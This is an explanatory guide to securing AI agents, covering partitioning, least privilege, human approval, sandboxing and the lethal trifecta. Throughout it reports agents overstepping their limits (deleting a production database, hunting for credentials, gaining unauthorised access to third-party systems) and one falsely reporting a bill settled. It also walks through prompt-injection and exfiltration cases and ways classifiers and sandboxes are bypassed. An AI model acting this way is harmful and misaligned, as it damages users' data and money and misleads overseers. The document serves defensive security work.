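# Basic security controls for AI agents: partitioning, least privilege and human approval

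## What an AI agent is and what the three controls do

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools on someone's behalf. A tool is a function or outside service the agent can call, such as reading mail, running a command or making a payment. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person still has to act on it before anything happens. An agent with access to a mailbox or a production database acts directly, so if it makes a mistake or someone manipulates it, it can delete files, leak records or send money to the wrong account.

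Three security controls limit that damage. Partitioning divides the system into parts so that a failure in one cannot freely reach the others. Least privilege grants only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Human approval blocks an action until a person approves it. All three controls are older than language models, and agent developers and government security agencies now recommend them for agents.

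### Four layers and one tool call

The word "agent" has no settled definition, but most accounts describe the same loop. In Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until the task is done or a person has to decide something. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides the system that runs this loop into four layers:

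- The model chooses the next action.
- The tools are the functions and services through which it can act.
- The harness is the software around the model that supplies its context, passes on its tool calls and runs the loop until the task ends.
- The execution environment is the machine, container or account in which the actions run.

Other bodies use slightly different definitions and terms. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) counts saved state and the resumption of interrupted work as part of the harness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffolding software" for what surrounds the model.

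In one of Anthropic's examples, an employee asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The harness assembles the context from standing instructions, the employee's request, descriptions of the available tools and the photographed receipts. The model reads the hotel bill and outputs a short piece of structured text that names a tool (submit an expense) and its arguments (vendor, amount, category). This tool call is only a proposal, and nothing outside the model has changed yet.

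The harness then checks the proposed call against policy, the written rules that software outside the model enforces. A rule might allow expenses under a hundred dollars and hold larger ones until the employee confirms them. If the call passes, the tool attaches a credential and sends a request from the execution environment to the company's expense system. A network filter around the environment can still block the request if that system is not a permitted destination. Suppose the expense system replies that the charge exceeds the nightly cap. The harness adds the reply to the context, and the model chooses its next step, perhaps asking the employee whether to look up the expense policy.

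Commercial products place checks along this path. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes those in the company's coding agent. Tools that cannot change anything run without approval, as do edits to files inside the project. Most other calls go to a permission classifier, a model that approves or blocks actions in place of a person. A separate filter scans each tool's result before it enters the context and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent. Results need their own check because the agent's model reads them as text in the same context as its instructions.

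### Four causes of a harmful action

Anthropic's account of auto mode gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: prompt injection, honest mistakes, overeager behaviour and a misaligned model.

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that makes an agent reading it follow someone else's instructions. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a direct form and an indirect form. The malicious text arrives through the user's input in the direct form, while in the indirect form an attacker plants it in a web page, a document or a tool's output. In the brief's example, an agent processing an inbox follows hidden instructions in an email from an unknown sender, collects sensitive messages and forwards them to the attacker.

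Security engineers have faced a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instruction and the rest as data. Developers can train a model to favour the instructions it should follow, or label outside content as data, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".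 A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into making a request on their behalf.

An agent can make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, even with no attacker involved. For instance, it may mistake a shared resource for a test copy. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else.

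An overeager agent understands the goal but does more to achieve it than the user would have approved. Anthropic's log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster and another that attempted migrations on a production database. In another case, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Such behaviour is hard to catch because each step looks like reasonable problem-solving.

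The fourth cause is a model that pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic described auto mode, it reported that it had not seen this in practice, though it tested every model for it. The company has since published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which, by its description, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. An outside observer can't always distinguish this cause from overeagerness. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote, gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. An observer could attribute that to either cause. A control that stops the action works in both cases, which is a good reason to build controls around actions rather than around diagnoses of their cause.

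The list leaves out the user as a source of harm. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

### Why a valid credential does not settle authorisation

Access control normally checks who is making a request and whether that identity has permission. An agent can pass both checks and still do something nobody wanted. Anthropic (2026), in a submission to NIST, gives three examples in which every credential is valid and every individual access is permitted. A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from one person, meaning only the messages that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes everything that fits either. An agent without email access passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation's description.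 An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters in shared storage.

Incident definitions written for human intruders fit these cases badly. NIST's definition depends on whether an event endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". The user did give the agent access to the calendar, but never authorized that particular use of it.

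Attackers can exploit the same gap. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, then changes contracts and approves payments. Because the actions run under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the attack is detected late. A credential determines what the system will permit, but it doesn't show whether the person wanted this action, on this object, for this task.

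### The three controls

Partitioning puts boundaries between the parts of an agent system. The most familiar boundary is a sandbox, an execution environment whose file, process and network limits are enforced from outside the agent. A designer can also separate a component that reads untrusted web pages from one that holds credentials, or keep logs where the agent cannot write to them. Partitioning can counter prompt injection by keeping hostile text away from the powerful parts of the system. For the other causes of harm, it confines the damage, whatever the agent was trying to do. It does not prevent harm within a part, so an agent confined to one folder can still ruin everything in that folder. It also does not stop harm that passes through the gaps designers leave so that the parts can work together.

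Least privilege limits what an agent can do with the things it can reach. An agent that summarises messages from one client does not need access to the whole mailbox or permission to send, and an agent that pays regular suppliers does not need to pay arbitrary recipients. This control is strongest against honest mistakes and overeagerness, since an agent cannot misuse a permission it lacks. It also limits what an attacker gains from a successful injection. However, it cannot remove permissions the task requires. An agent whose job is to delete emails must be allowed to delete them, so it can still delete the wrong ones. General-purpose assistants are even harder to restrict, because nobody knows in advance what users will ask for.

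Human approval is for actions that the task might require but that could go badly wrong. It can be a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve one specific action, or a plan review, in which a person approves the proposed steps before any of them runs. For example, if an agent told to "clean up old branches" tries to delete shared branches, a person who knows that the instruction meant only local copies can stop it. No fixed permission would catch this mistake. Approval works well against mistakes and overeagerness, and it works against injection or a misaligned goal when the resulting action looks wrong to the reviewer. It fails when the reviewer cannot understand the request, sees a misleading description of it or has stopped paying attention after many prompts. It also takes time, and an agent that needs permission for every step saves its user little work.

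### The 1975 principles and what a language model changes

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the reasoning behind these controls in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It lists eight design principles for shared computers. Four of them apply most directly to agents.

Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "least privilege" for the principle that every program and user should operate with the fewest privileges necessary for the job. They argued for it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it shows designers where to install "firewalls", which also supports partitioning. Separation of privilege requires two keys to open one lock, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Human approval applies this idea when the agent holds one key and a person holds the other.

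Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object and does not readily rely on remembered results of earlier checks. In one scenario in the joint agency guidance, a customer-support agent relies on permission decisions stored at start-up, and an attacker who compromises a scheduling component uses those stale decisions to reach account-management functions. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a faulty rule for granting access usually refuses requests it should allow, and someone soon notices. A faulty rule for forbidding access lets through requests it should block, which may go unnoticed.

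In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard in security work, but that complete mediation, which means checking every access, had not been widely adopted. Organisations are therefore deploying agents alongside existing systems that often do not check every access.

The principles also assume a kind of program that a language model is not. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, identify four difficulties:

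- **The trusted part is unpredictable.** Security engineers try to rest a system's safety on a small component that behaves the same way every time. In many agent systems the model is part of that component, and its output varies with sampling and context.
- **The right permissions depend on the task.** A phone app has a fixed purpose that its developer can describe in advance. An agent told to comment on one issue in a code repository needs write access to one comment box and nothing else, and the next request may need something different. By then the agent's context may already contain untrusted text, which could influence any policy that software derives from it.
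- **The place to check is unclear.** A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks says little about whether a payment is allowed. Rules about the web requests that result from those clicks carry more meaning.
- **Following new instructions is part of the job.** A tool's documentation has to change the agent's behaviour or the agent could not use the tool. A blanket ban on outside instructions would disable the agent along with the attack.

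The old principles still apply despite these difficulties, but they have to be enforced in the ordinary software around the large language model. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms small enough for people to inspect line by line, and nobody can inspect the model that way.

### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

A deterministic control is one that software enforces whatever the model outputs. If a sandbox has no network connection, for example, a prompt cannot create one. File limits, restrictions on egress (data or requests leaving the environment) and missing permissions also work this way. A probabilistic control detects bad behaviour or makes it less likely. Examples are training a model to resist injections, classifiers that flag suspicious text, and instructions in the prompt. A rule such as "ask before filing anything over a hundred dollars" is probabilistic if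 it is an instruction to the model and deterministic if the harness enforces it.

Human approval combines the two. Software can guarantee that the action waits for an answer, but not that the answer is right. The same holds when a permission classifier replaces the person. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic made this arrangement the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026.

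A very good probabilistic control can still leave a gap that an attacker can find by trying repeatedly. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a check that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports the same effect on a smaller scale. In a prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Misses also occur without an attacker. In Anthropic's test of auto mode, the classifier let through 17% of 52 overeager actions, a small sample drawn from real sessions.

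This is the main reason security bodies advise against relying on detection alone. The Frontier Model Forum recommends limits outside the model's reasoning that no manipulation of its context can override. David C adds that a filter for known phrases will always miss some injections, because an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways. David C also warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

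Detection also depends on signs of an attack, which a harmful request may not show. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, defences that compare an action with the user's wishes had no conflict to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the agent's environment could have prevented the theft, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials outside the files the agent could read.

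Deterministic controls can also fail, because they enforce exactly the rule someone wrote, including its mistakes. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could send data only to approved destinations, which had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to that service under an attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this with a narrower rule, under which a proxy passes only requests that carry the session's own token. The Frontier Model Forum adds that strict limits alone may make agents too much less useful, and suggests classifiers as a complement. The joint agency guidance likewise calls for several overlapping layers, so that a single missed detection or badly written rule is not enough to cause harm.

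## Map what the agent can reach and what harm it can complete

Before choosing controls, the people deploying an agent need to know what it could do if it made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. For example, an agent that handles a company's bills might read invoices from a shared inbox, check each one against the purchase order (the company's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price) and pay the supplier. Its owners can start by listing what it can reach and what can influence it.

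### Listing access and influence

1. List the data the agent can read, including data the task does not need. The invoice agent needs invoices, but the inbox also holds everything else people have sent there.
2. List the tools, and every action each one offers. A connection to the accounting system may let the agent edit supplier records as well as look them up.
3. List the credentials, and everything each one unlocks.
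4. List the destinations to which the agent can send data or money, such as email addresses, websites and bank accounts.
5. List the untrusted inputs, meaning any text that an outsider could have written and that reaches the model.

Credentials are easy to get wrong because people remember why they created one but may never have known everything it allows. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company that serves car rental firms. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS had created the access token to add and remove web domains, and its founder said the company had no idea that the token could also delete stored data. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the token had access to the whole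 account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. An inventory that listed credentials by purpose would have recorded this token as "manages domains" and missed that it could delete any database in the account.

The inventory should also cover backups. In the PocketOS case, the deletion cascaded, so the backups looked unavailable too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping permission to delete backups or change backup policy in a separate administrative domain that the agent cannot reach, even by requesting more access through the usual process.

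Untrusted text can arrive through systems the company trusts, such as a customer-support database, where customers wrote much of the content. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), a paper on a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data, describes attacks that start from such content. Internal files can also carry an attack. In one test case from *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), an agent checks invoices for fraud, and the attacker has planted a note among its working files. The note claims that a bank migration explains the mismatched account numbers on certain invoices, so that the agent will leave those invoices out of its fraud report. An agent that saves notes between tasks can also save a hostile instruction, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that the agent may act on that instruction long after the original source is gone.

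### Three measures of exposure

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, offers three measures for comparing deployments:

- The reachable surface is everything open to the agent: the data and systems it can get into, the tools it can use on them, and the places to which it can send something.
- The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after all enforced controls have done their work.
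- The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

Suppose the invoice agent's bank rejects payments beyond a total of $20,000 a day, and the agent cannot pay anything the next morning until an accountant has approved the previous day's payments. The reachable surface includes the whole bank account. The effective blast radius includes up to $20,000 a day in wrong payments, plus the disclosure of anything in the inbox that the agent can email out. The maximum completed effect in money is $20,000. If the accountant approves payments only once a week, that maximum rises to $100,000 over five working days, although the agent's tools and permissions have not changed.

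OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring human approval before a reply is sent limits what the agent can send, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them through another permitted path. A team that considered only the approved email would underestimate the harm the agent could do. OpenAI therefore suggests asking which outcomes are irreversible, costly or regulated, and which would be hard to detect afterwards.

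Other authors define "blast radius" differently. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* uses it to mean what one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision, which is close to OpenAI's maximum completed effect. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses it to mean the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's scope, which is closer to the reachable surface. OpenAI's definition is more useful for judging a design because, under that definition, adding a control that works reduces the blast radius.

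The financial stability paper also adapts a formula that banks use for loan losses, estimating expected harm as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times the blast radius. If each step has a chance *h* of a harmful action, the probability of at least one in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. With a chance of one in a thousand per step, that is about 9.5% over 100 steps and 18% over 200, so a longer run between reviews carries more risk even if the agent is just as reliable at each step.

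*h* is hard to estimate because harmful actions are rare and attackers change their methods, which makes past rates a poor guide. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying each action by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A deployer can usually establish impact and reversibility by inspecting the system, so they are a better place to start than likelihood.

### The lethal trifecta

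Some abilities are much more dangerous together than apart. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A prompt injection in the untrusted content can make the agent collect the private data and send it out.

An inbox can supply two of the three, since it holds private messages and anyone can write to it. If the agent can also send email, it has all three. A single tool can also supply all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. The connector could read public comments, open private code stores and publish changes. More often, the user combines the three by connecting separate tools, each of which looks reasonable on its own. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*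 describes the result as a bridge, where the instruction comes from one system, the data comes from another, and the agent sends the data to a third. The attacker may have no direct access to the system that holds the data.

The ability to communicate externally is the hardest of the three to list completely. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, collects cases in which developers overlooked a way out:

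- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Such an email could contain an image hosted on an attacker's site, and when the user opened it, the request for the image could carry data to the attacker.
- Notion's agent had a web search tool that accepted addresses as well as search terms. A researcher's PDF instructed it to put a company's client list into an address and search for that.
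- Claude's web tool could not open addresses that the model had made up, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and the agent spelled out its user's name by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic has since closed this route.

When listing destinations, a reviewer should include every request whose address the agent can choose, even if it can only choose from a fixed set of links.

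Willison argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three abilities, and that outside communication is usually the easiest to give up. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, available since June 2026, limits outside communication by restricting outgoing network requests. It does not keep hostile text out, so an injection can still make an answer wrong.

Newer models have weakened the case for such a strict rule but not removed it. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test 72 injection scenarios against Claude Code in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and they were not fully independent because they repeated the same 72 scenarios. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode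 could stop a software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions install a second, malicious package.

### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An attacker who wants an agent to delete records or pay a false bill does not need to get any data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the idea to include such attacks. Under this rule, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

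- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, such as a file, a customer record or an account balance. A new session starts with a fresh context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run autonomously without human approval or another reliable check.

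Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that receives a malicious message. The designer can break the attack at any one of three points, by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, by running it in a test environment without the real inbox, or by letting it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose outside communication before it gains that access. It then cannot send internal data out, but text from the web remains in its context and can still distort its answers.

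### What each permitted pair still allows

**Some agents have sensitive access and can change things, but read no untrusted input.** Meta's example is an internal coding agent that works on production systems and reads only material from approved authors. If that filter works, an outsider cannot inject instructions. The agent can still make mistakes, which Meta lists among the risks the rule does not cover. The PocketOS deletion involved no attacker. According to Abdelwahab, the agent decided that deleting the database was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older programming interface that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay there, so the same mistake would now be reversible even if the agent had the same two properties.

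**Some agents take untrusted input and can change things, but have no sensitive access.** Meta's example is a research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms from a sandbox with no saved logins. Meta's original diagram labelled all three pairs "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that this pair can do harm even without private data, and that an exception for it would complicate the rule. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it holds private data. On that reading, an agent without sensitive access can change only things that do not matter to the user's security, such as those in a sandbox cut off from production. Meta changed the diagram's label to "lower risk".

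The reply answers the objection by applying "sensitive" to more than private data. An agent that can pay from a company account has sensitive access even if it cannot read private documents, and a team that checks only for confidential data will misclassify it. The clarification also concerns security outcomes for the agent's user, so a research assistant that submits forms to arbitrary websites could still send spam to other people, a risk that Meta says the rule does not address.

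**Untrusted input and sensitive access, without the power to change things or communicate.** Meta's example is a travel assistant that searches the web and knows its user's private details. It asks for confirmation before any booking or payment, and it opens only addresses that trusted sources have returned. An injection cannot spend money directly, but it can mislead the person approving the payment. The fraud-checking agent in *SkillSafetyBench* only has to write a report, but if the planted note causes it to omit a mismatched account number, an employee may rely on the report and pay the false invoice. As the Copilot Cowork and Notion cases show, an agent may also appear to have only these two properties while an overlooked outgoing channel gives it the third.

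The rule is therefore useful for rejecting designs. An unsupervised agent with all three properties fails the test, even if its makers report that it resists prompt injection. An agent that passes may still be unsafe, and Meta itself presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### Mapping the invoice agent

The invoice agent has all three properties. It reads invoices written by outsiders. It can access the bank account and purchase orders, which are sensitive, and it changes state by making payments. The table shows a plausible first version in which the agent can also send email and edit supplier records.

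| Tool | Data or system reached | Effects the company can reverse | Effects it may not be able to reverse | Dangerous combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Invoices and all other messages | None, since reading changes nothing | Private text enters the agent's context and may go to an outside model provider | With email: a hostile message can make the agent forward other messages |
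| Look up purchase orders | Prices, quantities and suppliers | None, since reading changes nothing | Commercial terms enter the agent's context | With email: the agent can reveal one supplier's prices to another |
| Edit supplier records | Names, addresses and bank details | A false entry that someone finds before the next payment | Payments that have already gone to a false account | With payment: one false invoice can divert later payments for genuine ones |
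| Pay a supplier | The company's bank account | A scheduled payment that the bank has not yet sent | Money that has left the account | With the inbox: an outsider's text can influence who gets paid |
| Send email | Any address | An unsent draft | Disclosed information, or a promise to a supplier | With the inbox: the lethal trifecta |

Most of the danger is in the last column, even though no single row looks alarming, so OpenAI recommends reviewing tools together as well as one at a time. Its examples are access to sensitive data combined with the ability to send data externally, and a command line combined with unrestricted outbound network access. The table also needs revision when a tool changes, because an update can give a read-only connector write access.

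The table can also show which access to question first. The agent does not need to edit supplier records for its task, and an attacker could use that access to send the whole $20,000 daily limit to their own account. If the agent cannot edit the records and the bank accepts only payees already on file, the agent can still overpay or pay twice, but the money goes to real suppliers, whom the company can ask to return it. Up to $20,000 a day is still at risk, but a loss is easier to recover.

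Redirected payments are a standard test for agents of this kind. *A2AS* (2025) describes an invoice with a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's, and notes that employees cannot guarantee that they will check every invoice at scale. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for injection defences, an altered bill got past a filter designed to catch such attacks. The agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled, so anyone relying on its report would have had no reason to investigate.

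A similar test in *GreyZone* (2026) shows why the decision that ends a sequence of actions has to be independent. The test uses a banking assistant and an invoice with an attacker's note attached, and counts the attack as successful only if a payment goes through. In one run, the assistant retrieved the invoice, selected a payee and a payment method, and then asked the user to confirm because its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) included an instruction to do so. Unless software also enforces that confirmation, a reviewer should not count it as a safeguard when working out the maximum completed effect.

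Under the Rule of Two, the company has to remove a property or supervise the agent. It cannot easily remove untrusted input, because even a trusted supplier's invoice comes from outside, and someone may have broken into that supplier's mailbox. Removing access to the bank account would stop the agent from making payments. The remaining option is to let the agent prepare payments for a person to release, which gives up some of the automation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Matching invoices to purchase orders might qualify, depending on how sensitive the records are, but unsupervised payment would not.

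### The subscription renewal

A map of tools and data can still miss a harmful action that uses only permitted access. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier may be approved and the price within the payment limit, but a renewal is a new contract with legal consequences, and nobody asked the agent to enter into one.

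OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would handle a subscription renewal. The employee recognises a new commitment and asks a manager. The program stops because the renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that the renewal supports its task and attempt the payment. No attacker is involved, so keeping out untrusted text would not prevent the payment, and a limit on the amount would let it through.

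The company can prevent this only if its map records what each payment commits it to, as well as the amount. For the invoice agent, "pay a supplier" should become at least two entries: paying an invoice that matches an existing purchase order, and making any payment that creates a new obligation. The agent can complete the first within its limits, but the second needs approval from someone with authority to sign contracts.

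## Isolate the place where the agent runs

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach by changing how the operating system handles its requests. To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program must make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a sandbox, the kernel may block writes outside one folder, for instance, or give the program a view of the machine that contains no network. Any program that a sandboxed process starts inherits the same limits, so the agent cannot avoid them by writing and running a script.

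### One permitted command and one blocked command

Claude Code has a sandbox for the shell commands that its model runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, an open-source tool that gives a process a restricted view of the file system and network. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, a framework built into the operating system.

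By default, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can read almost everything on the computer. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy allows connections to the domains on a list, which starts empty.

Suppose the user has put a supplier's documentation site on the list, and the agent uses the download tool `curl` to save a file from that site in the project folder:

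1. Claude Code starts the command inside the sandbox. In "auto-allow" mode it doesn't ask the user first, because the sandbox limits what the command can do.
2. `curl` asks the proxy to connect to the site. The proxy finds the hostname on the list and opens the connection.
3. `curl` writes the file to the project folder, and the kernel allows it.

To test whether the sandbox blocks commands, Anthropic suggests asking the agent to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, which tries to create an empty file in the user's home folder. If the sandbox is working, the kernel refuses and the command fails. The agent has to run the command because commands the user types usually run outside the sandbox.

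When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code by default lets the model ask to run it again without the sandbox. Depending on the permission mode, a person or a classifier decides whether to allow this, or the command runs with no check. A rule that the user wrote earlier to allow that type of command also approves the retry. Claude Code also defaults to running commands unsandboxed if the sandbox cannot start, for example, because a component is missing. Both defaults depart, for the sake of convenience, from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. Administrators can use one setting to disable the retry and another to make Claude Code exit if the sandbox is unavailable.

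### Why file and network limits need each other

Without network limits, an agent can send out whatever it can read. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read credential files unless the user blocks access to those files. A manipulated agent with open network access could therefore read the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to servers, and send it to an attacker. Claude failed in this way in the phishing exercise, when it sent out an employee's cloud credentials.

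Without file limits, an agent can remove its own network limits. It could add a line to the script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal, or change Claude Code's settings. The next time either file loads, the change may take effect outside the sandbox, where the proxy's list does not apply.

For this reason, Claude Code's sandbox protects some files even inside the project folder, including Claude Code's settings and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. NVIDIA recommends blocking all writes to an agent's configuration files. It says the block should hold for known sensitive paths outside the project even if the user approves the write.

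The limits must also be in place before untrusted files load. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files take effect too early. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project containing a settings file with a malicious hook. Claude Code read the file at start-up and ran the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays reading such files until the user has agreed to trust the folder.

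### Choosing what to put inside the boundary

A deployer can isolate single commands or put the whole agent on another machine. The table draws on two Anthropic guides, *Choose a sandbox environment* and *Securely deploying AI agents*.

| What the boundary encloses | Strength | Cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single shell commands | Operating-system rules on a shared kernel | Very low | The agent's own file and web tools, local connectors and hooks, which all run outside |
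| The whole agent process | The same rules, now covering every tool | Low, but someone must list the folders and domains the agent needs | The host's kernel, writable folders and permitted domains |
| A container | Separate view of files, processes and network, but a shared kernel; depends on the configuration | Medium set-up effort, little slowdown | The host's kernel, plus any folders and credentials the operator puts inside |
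| A virtual machine | Strongest separation, with its own kernel | High set-up effort, more memory and start-up time | Folders shared with the host and permitted domains |
| A remote machine without the user's credentials | A virtual machine that also keeps the agent off the user's computer | Little set-up if a provider hosts it, but the work moves to the provider's systems | The copied project, permitted domains and whatever limited access the session has |

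Containers and virtual machines differ mainly in whether they share the host's kernel. According to the University of Cambridge's developer guidebook, a container is a process on the host's kernel, and attackers have escaped from containers through kernel flaws. A microVM, a small virtual machine with few simulated devices, runs its own kernel. To reach the host from inside a microVM, an attacker has to break through separation that the processor enforces.

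The ranking is less certain for other technologies. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for macOS, treats containers as weaker than microVMs but leaves the comparison with Seatbelt open. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but also enforces its policy there, so whether it is weaker than a microVM depends on which attacks the deployer expects. Anthropic notes that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, a program that intercepts a container's system calls and handles most of them itself. Flaws in the software that runs a virtual machine can also let an attacker escape.

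How much isolation slows an agent depends on the agent's work. Anthropic reports that gVisor adds almost nothing to pure computation but can make tasks that constantly open and close files 10 to 200 times slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports a slowdown of only 20–40% for reading files in sequence. Each new network connection took an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds, compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds that the agent waited for its model. Isolation may therefore slow a coding agent that compiles thousands of small files much more than an agent that reads patient records, which would barely slow down.

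Virtual machines now also start faster and use less memory. Firecracker, a microVM program that several agent hosting services use, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, which is fast enough to give every session its own machine. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are still excessive for a single 50-millisecond Python command, and proposes a lighter Linux sandbox designed to start in under 10 milliseconds.

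Designers also have to decide which parts of the agent belong inside the isolated environment. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork in a virtual machine on the user's computer. No component outside the virtual machine could grant the agent an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It reports that this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts what the agent's code can do. It also moved local connectors outside, partly because some need to reach programs on the host, such as databases. Users now have to trust those connectors as much as any other software they install.

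The user's skills also matter. Many Claude Code users are developers who can read a shell command and judge whether to allow an exception. Anthropic did not expect that of Cowork's users, so it chose a fixed boundary for them.

A remote machine can keep credentials out of an agent's reach and still let it do useful work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the cloud version of Claude Code, in which the agent's machine holds only a limited credential for a proxy. When the agent wants to upload code to GitHub, the proxy checks the destination and the branch (the line of development being changed), then attaches the real token. *Tracekit Box* (2026) applies the same idea to other services. Its virtual machine holds a placeholder, and a proxy on the host machine inserts the real credential only in requests whose destination exactly matches a listed host. Malicious code inside could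 still misuse the access during the session, but it could not copy the real credential and use it elsewhere.

### Keeping sessions apart

An agent that serves many people also needs boundaries between their sessions. Anthropic calls this "state isolation", meaning that one session's context and memory cannot leak into another or contaminate it.

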